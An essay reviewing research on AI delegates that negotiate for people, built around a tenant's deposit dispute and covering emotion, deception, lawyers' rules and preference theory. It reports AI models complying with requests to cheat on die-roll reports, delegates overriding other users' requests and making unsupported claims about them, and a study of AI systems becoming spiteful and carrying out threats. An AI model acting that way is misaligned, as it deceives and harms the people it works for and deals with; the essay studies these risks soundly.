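Mell and colleagues then had 190 people program an agent. Each person next bargained for ten minutes with what they believed was another participant's agent, and could then revise their own. Some faced a tough opponent that began by demanding nearly everything, and others faced a fair one.

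| Opponent | Endorsement of deception before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 |

The increase after a tough opponent was not significant by itself, but the decrease after a fair opponent was, as was the difference between the two changes. Mell, Lucas and Gratch's *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives separate results for each tactic. After a tough opponent, endorsement of outright misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09, although the tough opponents never lied. The opponent's politeness had no clear effect.

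These participants were about to send their agents to bargain with other people, so their resentment of one tough opponent would be incidental to those negotiations, much like the parking fine. But they may instead have learned something about how people negotiate, since novices get new evidence of this when they first meet a hard bargainer. Mell and colleagues think this could have hardened the participants. The change remained when the researchers took scores into account, so wanting revenge for a low score doesn't fully explain it. A delegate that receives harsher instructions after a bad negotiation should ask what its principal has learned and whether it applies to the next person.

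### Instructions that weaken guilt

Anger can make people harsher, but guilt often holds them back. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that delegating to AI can weaken that restraint, depending on how people instruct it.

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and everyone else had to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

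| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each roll | 95% |
| Rules | State what to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
| Training data | Pick one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

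In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their rates of honesty were very similar.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. Choosing a middle setting is also less explicit than typing "six" after rolling a one. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of the categories, so the way they counted honest people can't fully explain the pattern.

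They attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules for the machine has to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows one, report six," while someone who turns a dial toward profit doesn't. This suggests that vague delegation weakens guilt, but the researchers didn't show this directly. When they asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern.

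The tenant would probably give instructions in ordinary language, which produced results closer to those from rules than to those from the dial. In a further study, about a quarter of the 390 participants said their written instructions asked for some cheating, though independent raters put the figure at 40%. Participants asked for no more cheating from AI models than from people, but the models were much more likely than people to comply when asked to cheat on every roll.

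The tenant told her delegate to get back what it could, which resembles turning the dial toward profit. Suppose she did scratch part of the floor. If she wrote to the landlord herself, she might be unable to claim that the scratch was already there. Because she gave her delegate only a goal, she never has to decide whether she is willing to make that claim. Her reluctance to lie is an emotional preference too, and if her delegate doesn't account for it, the landlord could pay for damage she caused.

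Spelling out instructions helps in both lines of research. De Melo's participants had to decide about particular offers in advance, and they held to a standard of fairness. Among the people who delegated to a program in Köbis and colleagues' first two studies, those who had to spell out every report cheated least, though still more than people who reported for themselves. The tenant's delegate should at least ask her whether it may deny the scratch, instead of inferring permission from her goal.

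### Testing a feeling

These experiments suggest a test for whether a feeling reflects a settled concern. The delegate can ask whether the concern is stable over time, whether it is about the matter at hand, and whether the principal endorses it on reflection. The delegate needs all three questions because none is sufficient alone. Andrade and Ariely found that a decision made in a mood can persist as a habit, so stability is weak evidence of a settled concern. Anger about the matter at hand can still be out of proportion, and what the principal endorses may depend on when she reflects.

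Suppose the tenant says she wants to refuse the landlord's offer while the parking fine is still on her kitchen table. The delegate finds out when the offer expires and, if necessary, asks the landlord for another day. The next evening, it can ask her to rate several settlements afresh, such as $200, $250, and $200 with a written withdrawal of the accusation. It shouldn't ask "Do you still want to refuse?", because that encourages her to stay consistent with what she said the day before.

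If she still rejects the $200 but would take it after seeing a real repair bill from the landlord, her anger is about the dispute. If nothing about the floor or the landlord would change her answer, some of her anger may come from something else.

If her answers from the two days conflict, the delegate can show her both and ask which it should act on, and why. She may say that she was upset yesterday and would rather have the money. Or she may say that she still thinks the landlord is wrong but is too tired to care. Tiredness also passes, so the delegate should then be as suspicious of today's acceptance as of yesterday's refusal. If the landlord won't extend the deadline, the delegate can't check whether her answer is stable, but it can still ask the other questions. The delegate can use the test to interpret her anger, but not to overrule her.

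A delegate should handle grief differently. Suppose a widower asks his delegate to arrange his wife's burial. The cheapest plot is near their flat, but he wants to bury her in the village where she grew up, which costs $2,000 more. His grief will probably weaken over the next year, and if he decided then, he might choose the cheaper plot. A delegate that discounted every feeling that fades would book the cheaper plot now, against his wishes.

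That would be a mistake, because grief can fade while the reason for it remains. In *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018), the philosopher Berislav Marušić reflects on how his grief for his mother diminished although her death remained just as much a reason to grieve. If the widower feels less next year, he won't have discovered that his wife mattered less. To judge whether his concern is stable, the delegate should therefore ask whether he will still think her burial place mattered, not whether he will still feel as he does today. His wish is about her, and he may well be glad in ten years that he acted on it.

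His grief can still make him vulnerable to other pressures. If a salesman tells him that a $6,000 coffin would show how much he loved her, the delegate can ask whether she would have wanted one and look for the same coffin at a lower price. It has no reason to ask him to wait a day before deciding on the village.

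## How AI delegates bargain for people

The widower's delegate can arrange the burial he wants only if it learns about the village, which he may not think to mention. It then has to act on that knowledge, for example by turning down the cheaper plot, and the people it deals with have to take its answers seriously.

Companies that build AI delegates are still working out how the delegates should behave. *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"), a Swedish news article by Colliander (2026), relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers act in negotiations. Colliander writes that a machine has to be loyal to its client without trampling on the other side. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well AI delegates negotiate, though most involved cheap goods or points in a game.

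### What a short interview finds out

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should negotiate. Each employee's answers became their delegate's instructions. Each delegate had $100 to spend and could post listings, haggle and close deals in the company's chat system, but could not consult its principal during the process. The delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

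Participants were broadly satisfied. They rated their deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where each end meant that a deal was unfair to one of the parties, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the delegates, and they were mostly selling things they wanted to get rid of.

Anthropic describes an interview about goods, prices and negotiating style, and mentions no question about which belongings people were attached to, whom they would rather sell to, or what offer would insult them. Some participants raised such preferences anyway. One man said he would be dealing with coworkers, so he wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler" and to help people take up new hobbies. Another participant's delegate offered a free day with her dog and arranged it with a colleague's delegate, and the outing took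 place. Neither wish would have brought in any money. A delegate can respect such wishes if the person it represents mentions them, but many people won't think to do so.

The delegates had to guess the rest. One of them worked out its principal's taste in snowboards but bought him the same one he already owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much a delegate learns about a person's preferences from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. They also ranked ten books by how much each interested them, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with their delegate's. The delegate and the person agreed on which of two books was more appealing 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

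Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a modest improvement on guessing. The delegates then traded well. The researchers concluded that the market fell short mostly because the delegates didn't know enough about the people they represented.

The tenant's delegate can tell without an interview that she prefers $250 to $200, but it has to ask her whether she prefers $250 alone to $200 with an apology. If a general chat about her attitude to landlords were as uninformative as the chat about reading, the delegate would get comparisons involving an apology wrong almost four times in ten. This is another reason to have her rate particular settlements.

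### Tone and price

An angry principal can tell a delegate to be tough. One participant in the office market told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no clear benefit from such instructions. Sellers who gave them were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The price difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for this. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay significantly less.

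This suggests that principals influence a deal more through the prices they name than through the attitude they ask for. If the tenant acts on her anger by telling her delegate to "be tough with him", she may change little except the wording of the emails, but if she sets a $333 minimum, she determines which offers the delegate can accept.

The evidence for this is limited. The market was so small that a moderate effect could have gone undetected, and the researchers had not tried to make it competitive. People who name high prices may also own better things. Still, the result suggests that friendliness cost little for the man who wanted to seem nice. The prices don't measure whether his coworkers enjoyed dealing with him, which was what he had asked for.

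The delegates did respond to instructions about style. One employee asked for a delegate that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It tipped its hat, wiped away a tear at the thought of owning a folding bike, and bargained the seller's delegate down from $75 to $65.

The choice of model made more difference. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted for the real exchange. In two of the runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the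 same bike to the same buyer for $38. When Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again mattered more than the instructions.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker delegate, didn't seem to mind. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If each person had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

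Anthropic concludes that people with weaker delegates may lose out without realizing it. That is a danger, especially if people see only the deal their delegate made. But these participants ranked the four runs after seeing the results of all of them, without knowing which models had produced them. Some may have cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars. Someone who got a book she had been meaning to read might not mind paying an extra $2.45.

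*Choose Your Agent* avoids this ambiguity by privately telling each player how much each color of chip is worth to them. Players traded the chips in groups of three. The AI's proposals created more total gain than the players' own proposals in every condition. But players with an AI advisor or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to the kinds of trades people make without help. The paper calls this a "human filter" and attributes the AI delegate's better results to bypassing it.

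When the experiment assigns each chip's value, the filter can only reduce a player's gains, because the player has no reason to be fond of a red chip. When people sell their own belongings, the filter might stop a delegate from selling a grandmother's lamp that the owner would rather keep, even at an excellent price. The chip experiment is therefore good evidence that people misjudge trades, but it can't show what they would lose if a delegate ignored their own preferences.

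### Delegates told to be angry

An AI delegate may still show emotion when it bargains. The models behind today's delegates learned from human writing, and a few words in a prompt can make them bargain as a person in a particular mood would.

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, had language models haggle with each other over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. The researchers assigned each buyer and seller one of five emotions or none. In the prompt, they named the emotion, added a line of advice and told the model to show the emotion throughout the conversation. They don't claim that the models felt anything.

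| Buyer's assigned emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 10.1% |
| None | 15.33% | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 8.0% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.39% | 0.0% |

The deal rates are low partly by design. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the lowest price the seller could accept, so there should have been no deal. In the other half, the budget was 20% above the full retail price. Even if all the angry buyers' deals came from that half, they closed fewer than one in a hundred of the deals open to them.

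Fearful buyers got the largest discounts but seldom bought anything. If a failed negotiation counts as no discount, happy buyers averaged about 2.9% off (0.2891 × 10.1%), buyers without an emotion about 1.3%, and fearful buyers about 0.6%. Fearful buyers may have got larger discounts because they accepted only unusually good prices.

The sellers conceded more to angry buyers, lowering their price in each round by an average of 12.7% of the retail price, compared with 4.5% for happy buyers. People in the early experiments also conceded more to angry messages. Negotiations averaged about 6 turns with angry buyers and nearly 14 with happy ones, so part of the difference may come from sellers making their largest concessions early. The angry buyers still didn't benefit, because they rejected the better offers.

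The prompts included advice that was odd for a buyer, such as telling the angry model to "resist aggressive discount requests", which only a seller would need to do. But when Luca and colleagues named the emotion without giving any advice, the deal rates were similar. Anger had the same effect in all five models they tested. These models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less capable than current ones, and each bargained only against a copy of itself.

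The prompts gave these buyers an emotion but no reason for it, and no amount that would have put things right. The tenant is angry about an accusation, and she would gladly take $400, since her minimum is $333. A delegate told only to act angry might refuse that offer too. To carry out her emotional preference, it needs to know which offers she would refuse.

The experiment also suggests a risk it didn't test. An enraged principal may write her instructions in capital letters, and her anger could affect how the delegate bargains, even if she only meant to give it instructions. If naming an emotion in a prompt can stop nearly all deals, a developer should at least check whether a delegate with the same $333 minimum accepts the same offers after a furious message as after a calm one.

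### Warmth and dominance

Showing emotion can still help a delegate in one part of a negotiation and hurt it in another. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each faced every other one, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. In one scenario, the two sides bargained only over the price of a chair. In the others, a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate had several issues to settle, so each side could give way on those that mattered less to it.

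The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm negotiators reached deals more often in both kinds of scenario, and they left a better impression on the other side. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm negotiators earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant negotiators claimed more of the value in the deals they reached.

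Whether a warm delegate earns more than a cold one therefore depends on how many extra deals it closes and how much it concedes in each. Suppose a warm delegate settles nine deposit disputes in ten, for an average of $400, while a cold one settles seven in ten, for an average of $480. The warm delegate brings in 0.9 × $400 = $360 per dispute, and the cold one 0.7 × $480 = $336. If the cold delegate's settlements averaged $550 instead, it would bring in $385 per dispute, more than the warm one.

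These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign people to write warm or cold instructions. People who thought to make a negotiator sympathetic may also have written better instructions in other ways. Still, tone was correlated with large differences in results in the competition, but not detectably in the small office market. Competition entrants had time to test and refine whole strategies, whereas most of the Anthropic employees in the office market gave their delegates a few remarks about style.

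A delegate without emotions has a material reason to be warm, even toward another machine. The AI negotiators in the competition rated their experience of each negotiation, and their ratings correlated with those of people who bargained against the same kinds of agents (*r* = 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings also apply to negotiations with people.

For some principals, though, a delegate's tendency to reach deals is a fault. If the tenant would rather have nothing than take $200 from this landlord, a warm delegate that keeps the conversation going until he offers $210 hasn't helped her. A competition that scores negotiators by points can't reward a refusal that the principal would have wanted.

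### When a machine refuses or makes the offer

The landlord might accept a refusal from the tenant but resent the same refusal from software. Americans overall rated the two about equally appropriate, but in Niszczota and Antoniou's detailed results, software's refusals rated slightly lower for offers like his. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), participants rated refusing 2 out of 10 about 0.09 lower when a language model refused on someone's behalf than when the person refused, and refusing an offer of zero 0.11 lower. Both gaps are small and may be due to chance, since neither is statistically significant after correcting for the eleven offers tested.

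People judge a division of money more harshly when a machine makes it. In a separate experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou, 1,153 people in Britain rated ways of splitting £10 when the recipient had no say. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate, whether a person or a model acting for that person made the decision. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when the model chose them, including the equal one. Since an equal split is as fair from a model as from a person, some participants may have objected to the delegation itself.

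The American participants also rated refusals of a model's offers. They considered it more acceptable to refuse a model than a person when the offer was 6 or more out of 10, but not when it was low. The researchers had predicted a larger difference for low offers. Perhaps turning down a generous person seems rude, and people don't think they owe a machine the same courtesy.

People's behavior may differ from what they consider appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou describe a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues in which responders in the ultimatum game raised their minimum acceptable offers when a language model made the offer. In another 2025 study, by Borthakur and colleagues, people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI system than from a person, and reported more negative emotions afterwards.

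Responders in Alan Sanfey's brain-scanning study were more forgiving of low offers from a computer than from a person, but that computer represented nobody. When a model acts for a person, that person profits from a low offer. Niszczota and Antoniou also suggest that people may see the model as a way for the person it represents to avoid blame. If the landlord sends his $200 offer through an AI delegate, the tenant may think he wants to keep $800 without calling her a liar himself.

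As more proposers use AI, the people receiving their offers may become more inclined to refuse, even if the offers get no worse. Emotion-free delegates would keep accepting, so their decisions could move further from what their principals want.

### The cost of looking like an AI

The landlord's opening offer may also depend on whether he thinks he is dealing with a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this with 2,234 Americans in an online game. Groups of three had up to two minutes to agree on how to split 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. Each group played ten rounds. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were people, and they didn't know their own labels. Any difference in how people treated the "AI" players must have come from the label,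 not from the way a machine bargains.

In groups that included both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. Other players included them in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, but 71% of the earnings gap came from getting less in the deals they did join. They also received lower opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI also offered less to opponents labelled AI.

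The label may have lowered offers because people expected an AI to settle for less, or because they felt they owed it less. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners, even though players could see how their "AI" opponents bargained.

Godazgar and colleagues expected people to be kinder to an AI that represented somebody. They told some groups that the AI players were acting independently and others that each was a human's delegate. The gap was £0.160 per round when the AI players were described as independent and £0.148 when they were described as delegates. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, though a modest benefit remains possible. People apparently gave little thought to the person who would bear the loss.

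The tenant could therefore lose money by letting the landlord know that software represents her, whatever that software does about her feelings. The amount is hard to estimate because players in the game always risked being left out, so an "AI" player may have accepted a poor share for fear of getting nothing. The landlord can't replace the tenant with somebody else, but he makes the final offer and may be tempted to make it lower for a machine.

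A floor he can verify should help whichever explanation is right. If the tenant can't give him one, she might do better to let the delegate draft her messages and then send them herself.

### Several delegates and a shared pot

A delegate can also affect people who have no part in its instructions. In *Choose Your Agent*, when some players in a group handed their turns to an AI delegate, it made better proposals for everyone to choose from, and the gains of players who weren't using the AI rose by 21.6%. The delegates made money by finding trades that both sides wanted, without taking advantage of the unassisted players.

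In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on four everyday tasks in which several users shared something, such as a budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate delegate than when one agent served everybody. Some delegates overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Some groups also stalled as they grew.

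The rules of the two experiments may explain much of the contrast. In the chip game, nobody can take another player's chips without their consent, so a delegate has to offer something in return. When people share a pot of money, one delegate can use up what another person needed. The users in these tasks were simulated, so the results can't show how angry real people would have been to find their requests ignored.

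Suppose the tenant had a flatmate who owned half of the $1,000 deposit, isn't angry, and needs $100 by Friday. If her delegate refuses the $200, it also turns down his half to act on her emotional preference. If his delegate accepts, the landlord gets away with lying at her expense. Either delegate might also tell the landlord that both tenants agree when nobody has asked the other tenant.

Some of the remedies Paliskara and colleagues tried were simple. When delegates shared a budget, naming a leader and stating the priorities improved the results. In group food orders, blocking delegates from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again did. A similar rule could stop the tenant's delegate from answering the landlord until it had read the message about Friday.

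## What a faithful representative owes

A delegate that has read every message can still disagree with its principal about what to do. Suppose the tenant rents alone, has seen the $200 offer, and replies that she would rather see the money burn. Her delegate has reviewed her photographs and the landlord's emails and judges that she would be better off taking the $200. Under the authority claim, it must still refuse the offer because the decision is hers. Politicians and lawyers have argued for centuries about whether a representative should defer in such cases.

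### Judgment and instructions

In 1774 Bristol elected two members of parliament who disagreed about what they owed their voters. Henry Cruger was willing to follow the voters' instructions. Edmund Burke, in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, told them that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgment for their opinion. Political theorists now call a representative like Burke a trustee and one like Cruger an instructed delegate. A trustee who thought the $200 best for the tenant would take it, while an instructed delegate would turn it down.

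Much of Burke's argument doesn't apply to the tenant. He thought members of parliament should seek the good of the whole nation, whereas her delegate works only for her. He also complained that instructions let people settle a question hundreds of miles from the debate about it, but the tenant can read the landlord's arguments on her phone. Burke conceded that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will, but he counted lawmaking among "matters of reason and judgement, and not of inclination". The deposit dispute involves both judgment and will. Her delegate may well be better than she is at judging whether a court would believe the landlord, but whether she can stand to take his money is closer to a matter of will.

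Bristol's voters could also vote Burke out. His support for freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics angered many of them, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when he saw that he would lose. The tenant can dismiss her delegate too, but she will still be bound by any settlement it has already signed.

Hanna Pitkin (1967) argued in *The Concept of Representation* that neither model works when pushed to its limit. Someone who regularly does the opposite of what people want isn't representing them, and neither is someone they use like a tool. Pitkin thought a representative should act in people's interest while staying responsive to them. The representative may sometimes disagree with them, but then owes them an explanation of why their wishes conflict with their interest. How much freedom a representative should have depends partly on what an interest is. If an expert can identify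 it without asking, as a doctor can identify an infection, the case for trusting the expert is stronger. If it depends on what people care about, the expert has to ask them.

A delegate that followed Pitkin would tell the tenant why it thought she was making a mistake. Members of parliament can't consult every voter on every bill, so they often explain their votes afterward. The delegate can reach the tenant in a minute, so it has little excuse to act first and explain later.

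### How lawyers handle an angry client

Lawyers often have clients like the tenant. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most US states have adopted in some version, a lawyer must abide by the client's decision about whether to settle. A separate rule covers clients whose capacity to decide is impaired, but ordinary anger would hardly qualify. The lawyer must also give candid advice, which may cover moral, economic and social factors as well as the law. A lawyer could tell the tenant that refusing is a waste of $200, or that she is being unfair to a man who may have made an honest mistake. If she still wanted to refuse, the lawyer would have to refuse for her.

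The official comments on the rules address two situations an AI delegate will often face. Under one comment, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly pass it on, unless the client has already said such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it. A client can therefore set a minimum in advance, and can withdraw the lawyer's authority at any time. Another comment lets a lawyer delay telling a client something if the client would probably react imprudently to hearing it immediately. Its example is a psychiatric diagnosis that the psychiatrist thinks would harm the client if disclosed, so it gives little support to a delegate that hides a $200 offer until the tenant has calmed down.

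Lawyers also tend to weigh offers differently from the people they represent. In *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (1997), Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie asked lawyers, and college students playing litigants, to evaluate settlement offers. They varied whether an offer looked like a gain or a loss, whether an earlier figure had set expectations, and whether the other side had behaved in a way the litigant might want the settlement to make up for. None of these differences should matter to someone who compares only the money from settling with the money expected from a trial, and they affected the lawyers much less than the students.

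Korobkin and Guthrie argue that a lawyer's influence makes settlement more efficient when the client has made a cognitive error, but not when the client has different preferences and goals. If the landlord first demands $5,000 for the floor, and the tenant then finds his $200 offer generous, the demand has distorted her view of it and her lawyer should tell her so. But if she wants him to answer for a lie, that may be her goal rather than an error.

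It can be hard to tell an error from a goal. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, studied reactive devaluation, people's tendency to think less of an offer because their opponent made it. If the tenant would take $200 when a mediator proposes it but not when the landlord does, a lawyer could call that a bias. But the landlord's offer also shows the tenant what he thinks she will put up with, and a mediator's proposal doesn't.

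Lawyers are not a reliable standard of good judgment either. Wistrich and Rachlinski (2013), in *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation*, put hypothetical cases to nearly 400 lawyers, mostly at professional meetings in the United States and Canada, and found them prone to many of the errors that probably mislead their clients. Belton, Thomson and Dhami (2014), in *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement*, found that presenting a case in terms of gains or losses changed the decisions of both lawyers and other professionals. The lawyers in the 1997 study may have looked so rational partly because they were compared with students.

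A detached representative can also misread what a client wants from an apology. *Apologies and Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2009) describes experiments in which people imagined being hurt in a collision between a cyclist and a pedestrian. When the other party apologized and took full responsibility, participants were less angry and more likely to accept a given offer. In some circumstances they also lowered the sum they considered fair. Lawyers who imagined representing the same client raised that sum, but only if a court would be able to hear the apology, so they seem to have valued it as evidence.

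In an article from the University of Illinois, Robbennolt explains that an apology can meet some of the needs that lead people to sue, such as the need for respect and assurance that the same thing won't happen again. An emotion-free delegate would react as the lawyers did. If the landlord admitted during bargaining that the floor was already damaged, the delegate would use the admission to demand the other $800. The tenant might have preferred to thank the landlord and settle for half.

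But a delegate's detachment can also help. Robbennolt cites evidence that onlookers are better than recipients at telling sincere apologies from insincere ones, because recipients feel some obligation to accept. A delegate could point out that "I'm sorry you're upset" admits nothing, and let the tenant decide whether it is enough for her. Clients do insist on making such decisions themselves. In research by Gerald Williams that Robbennolt also cites, 53% of the cases that went to trial did so because the lawyer could not persuade the client to settle.

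### What she would want if she knew more

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, John Harsanyi (1977) distinguishes people's manifest preferences from their true ones, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. On this theory, a delegate could ignore the tenant's fury and still claim to be giving her what she truly wants.

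The theory works well for mistakes of fact, such as thinking that the landlord invented a repair he paid for. But the delegate doesn't have to guess what the tenant would want without the mistake, because it can show her the bill. If she still refuses after it has shown her everything, the theory supports her refusal, unless the delegate adds that nobody in the right state of mind turns down $200. Adding that assumes what the defenders of the emotion-free delegate need to prove.

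The idea of full information is also hard to make sense of. David Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that people can learn what some lives are like only by living them, and that living one life changes how a person sees another. To compare her two options with full information, the tenant would have to know what it is like to have signed and what it is like to have refused, without either experience changing how she sees the other.

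Peter Railton's version of the theory, in *Facts and Values* (1986), identifies a person's good with what her fully informed self would want her to want, given her actual situation. A perfectly informed tenant might not mind the landlord's lie, because she knows how common such lies are. But she would also know that her actual self will lose sleep for a week if she signs, and might advise her to refuse. So on this version, even an adviser who no longer shares the tenant's anger can have reason to take it into account.

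### Laundering preferences

Other arguments for filtering a preference aim to protect someone besides the person who has it. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin asks whether a society that tries to satisfy people's preferences should first discard some of them, such as malicious ones. He distinguishes input filters, which remove a preference before anybody counts it, from output filters, which count every preference but rule out certain results. A right not to be tortured is an output filter because it holds however many people want the torture and whatever their reasons. Goodin also defends input filters, and points out that people often apply them to themselves. For example, people who have to defend a proposal in public tend to leave out motives they would be ashamed to mention.

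Goodin was writing about collective decisions, in which one person's malice could help determine how everybody lives, but the tenant's delegate isn't making policy. If it filters her inputs, it removes her ill will toward the landlord from its objective and then accepts the $200 in her name. If it filters outputs, it can refuse the money as she asks but decline to lie about him. Filtering outputs is also more practical because the delegate doesn't need to work out how much of her refusal is malice.

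Harsanyi excludes all clearly antisocial preferences, such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", from social utility. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain one unit of satisfaction from watching a man's humiliation, and the man would lose 500 units. A utilitarian who counts every preference has to approve of the humiliation, because the total rises by 500. Harsanyi leaves out the crowd's satisfaction, so only the man's loss remains. He argues that utilitarians care about other people out of goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help with that person's hostility toward another.

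Critics can reply that the crowd's pleasure is as real as any other. If morality consists in satisfying preferences, it is unclear why the crowd's should be left out, and Harsanyi seems to have brought in a separate moral standard to exclude them. His list also causes a more direct problem for the tenant, because it excludes resentment as well as sadism. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes resentment as a reaction to others' ill will or indifference toward us. A delegate that used Harsanyi's list would discard the tenant's anger at being lied to along with any wish she had to see the landlord suffer.

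### Telling fairness from spite

A wish for fair treatment and a wish to hurt the landlord can lead to the same minimum acceptable offer. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gave a tenant with *a* = 1 a minimum of about $333. Now take a spiteful tenant, who loses 50 cents' worth of satisfaction for each dollar the landlord gets, whatever he has done. An offer of *x* leaves him with 1000 − *x*, so accepting it is worth

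*x* − 0.5(1000 − *x*)

to her. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth zero. She therefore accepts when 1.5*x* ≥ 500, which also makes her minimum about $333.

The two tenants behave differently if the landlord makes amends by paying back the whole $1,000. The tenant who disliked being behind him has no reason to keep spending money to make him lose more. The spiteful tenant would still pay $100 for something that cost him $300, because −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. A delegate that knows only the $333 can't tell which tenant it represents, but it can ask her what would put things right. If she names something the landlord could do, such as withdrawing the accusation, she probably has a grievance. If nothing he did would be enough, and she would want him hurt even if he had told the truth about the floor, she is spiteful.

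*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, 2023) examines the risk that AI systems themselves will be spiteful, meaning that they want others to be worse off as an end in itself. Such a system would be more willing to start a conflict or carry out a threat, and less interested in a settlement that benefits both sides. Developers could produce one by accident, for instance by training systems in competition with each other, so that one gains from another's losses. A spiteful system might also do well in training because others believe its threats and give way. This is the strategic claim applied to machines, since training could reward the same temper that wins the tenant $333.

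A delegate that refuses $200 on the tenant's instructions isn't spiteful in this sense. Its refusal concerns one landlord and one deposit, and it ends if the tenant changes her mind. But if a developer trained delegates on thousands of grievances and rewarded them for punishing the other side, a model might learn to favor hurting opponents in general. It would be safer to leave the grievance in the principal's instructions than to train the model to hold grudges.

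Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton are concerned with the preferences of AI systems, but delegates could also make it easier for people to act on spite. An angry tenant might plan to write to the landlord's bank, employer and all the landlord's neighbors, but give up after the first letter. Software doesn't get tired, so people may carry out hostile plans they would once have abandoned.

### Norms for the job

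Perhaps the tenant's preferences are the wrong place to start. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on, rather than build it simply to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's combined. They argue that preferences don't capture the full content of what people value, and that people may have no common scale for comparing values that conflict.

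For the tenant's delegate, this means asking what tenants and landlords could both accept from someone who negotiates for another person. A landlord who may soon send a delegate of his own could accept that the tenant's delegate takes her side, keeps her secrets and turns down offers she hates, but not that it forges evidence. Lawyers' rules similarly let a lawyer be partial within limits that protect the other side. But the standards also depend on who negotiates them. If they come from the companies that build delegates, or from landlords who use them by the thousand, a norm of being "reasonable" could end up meaning that tenants take the $200.

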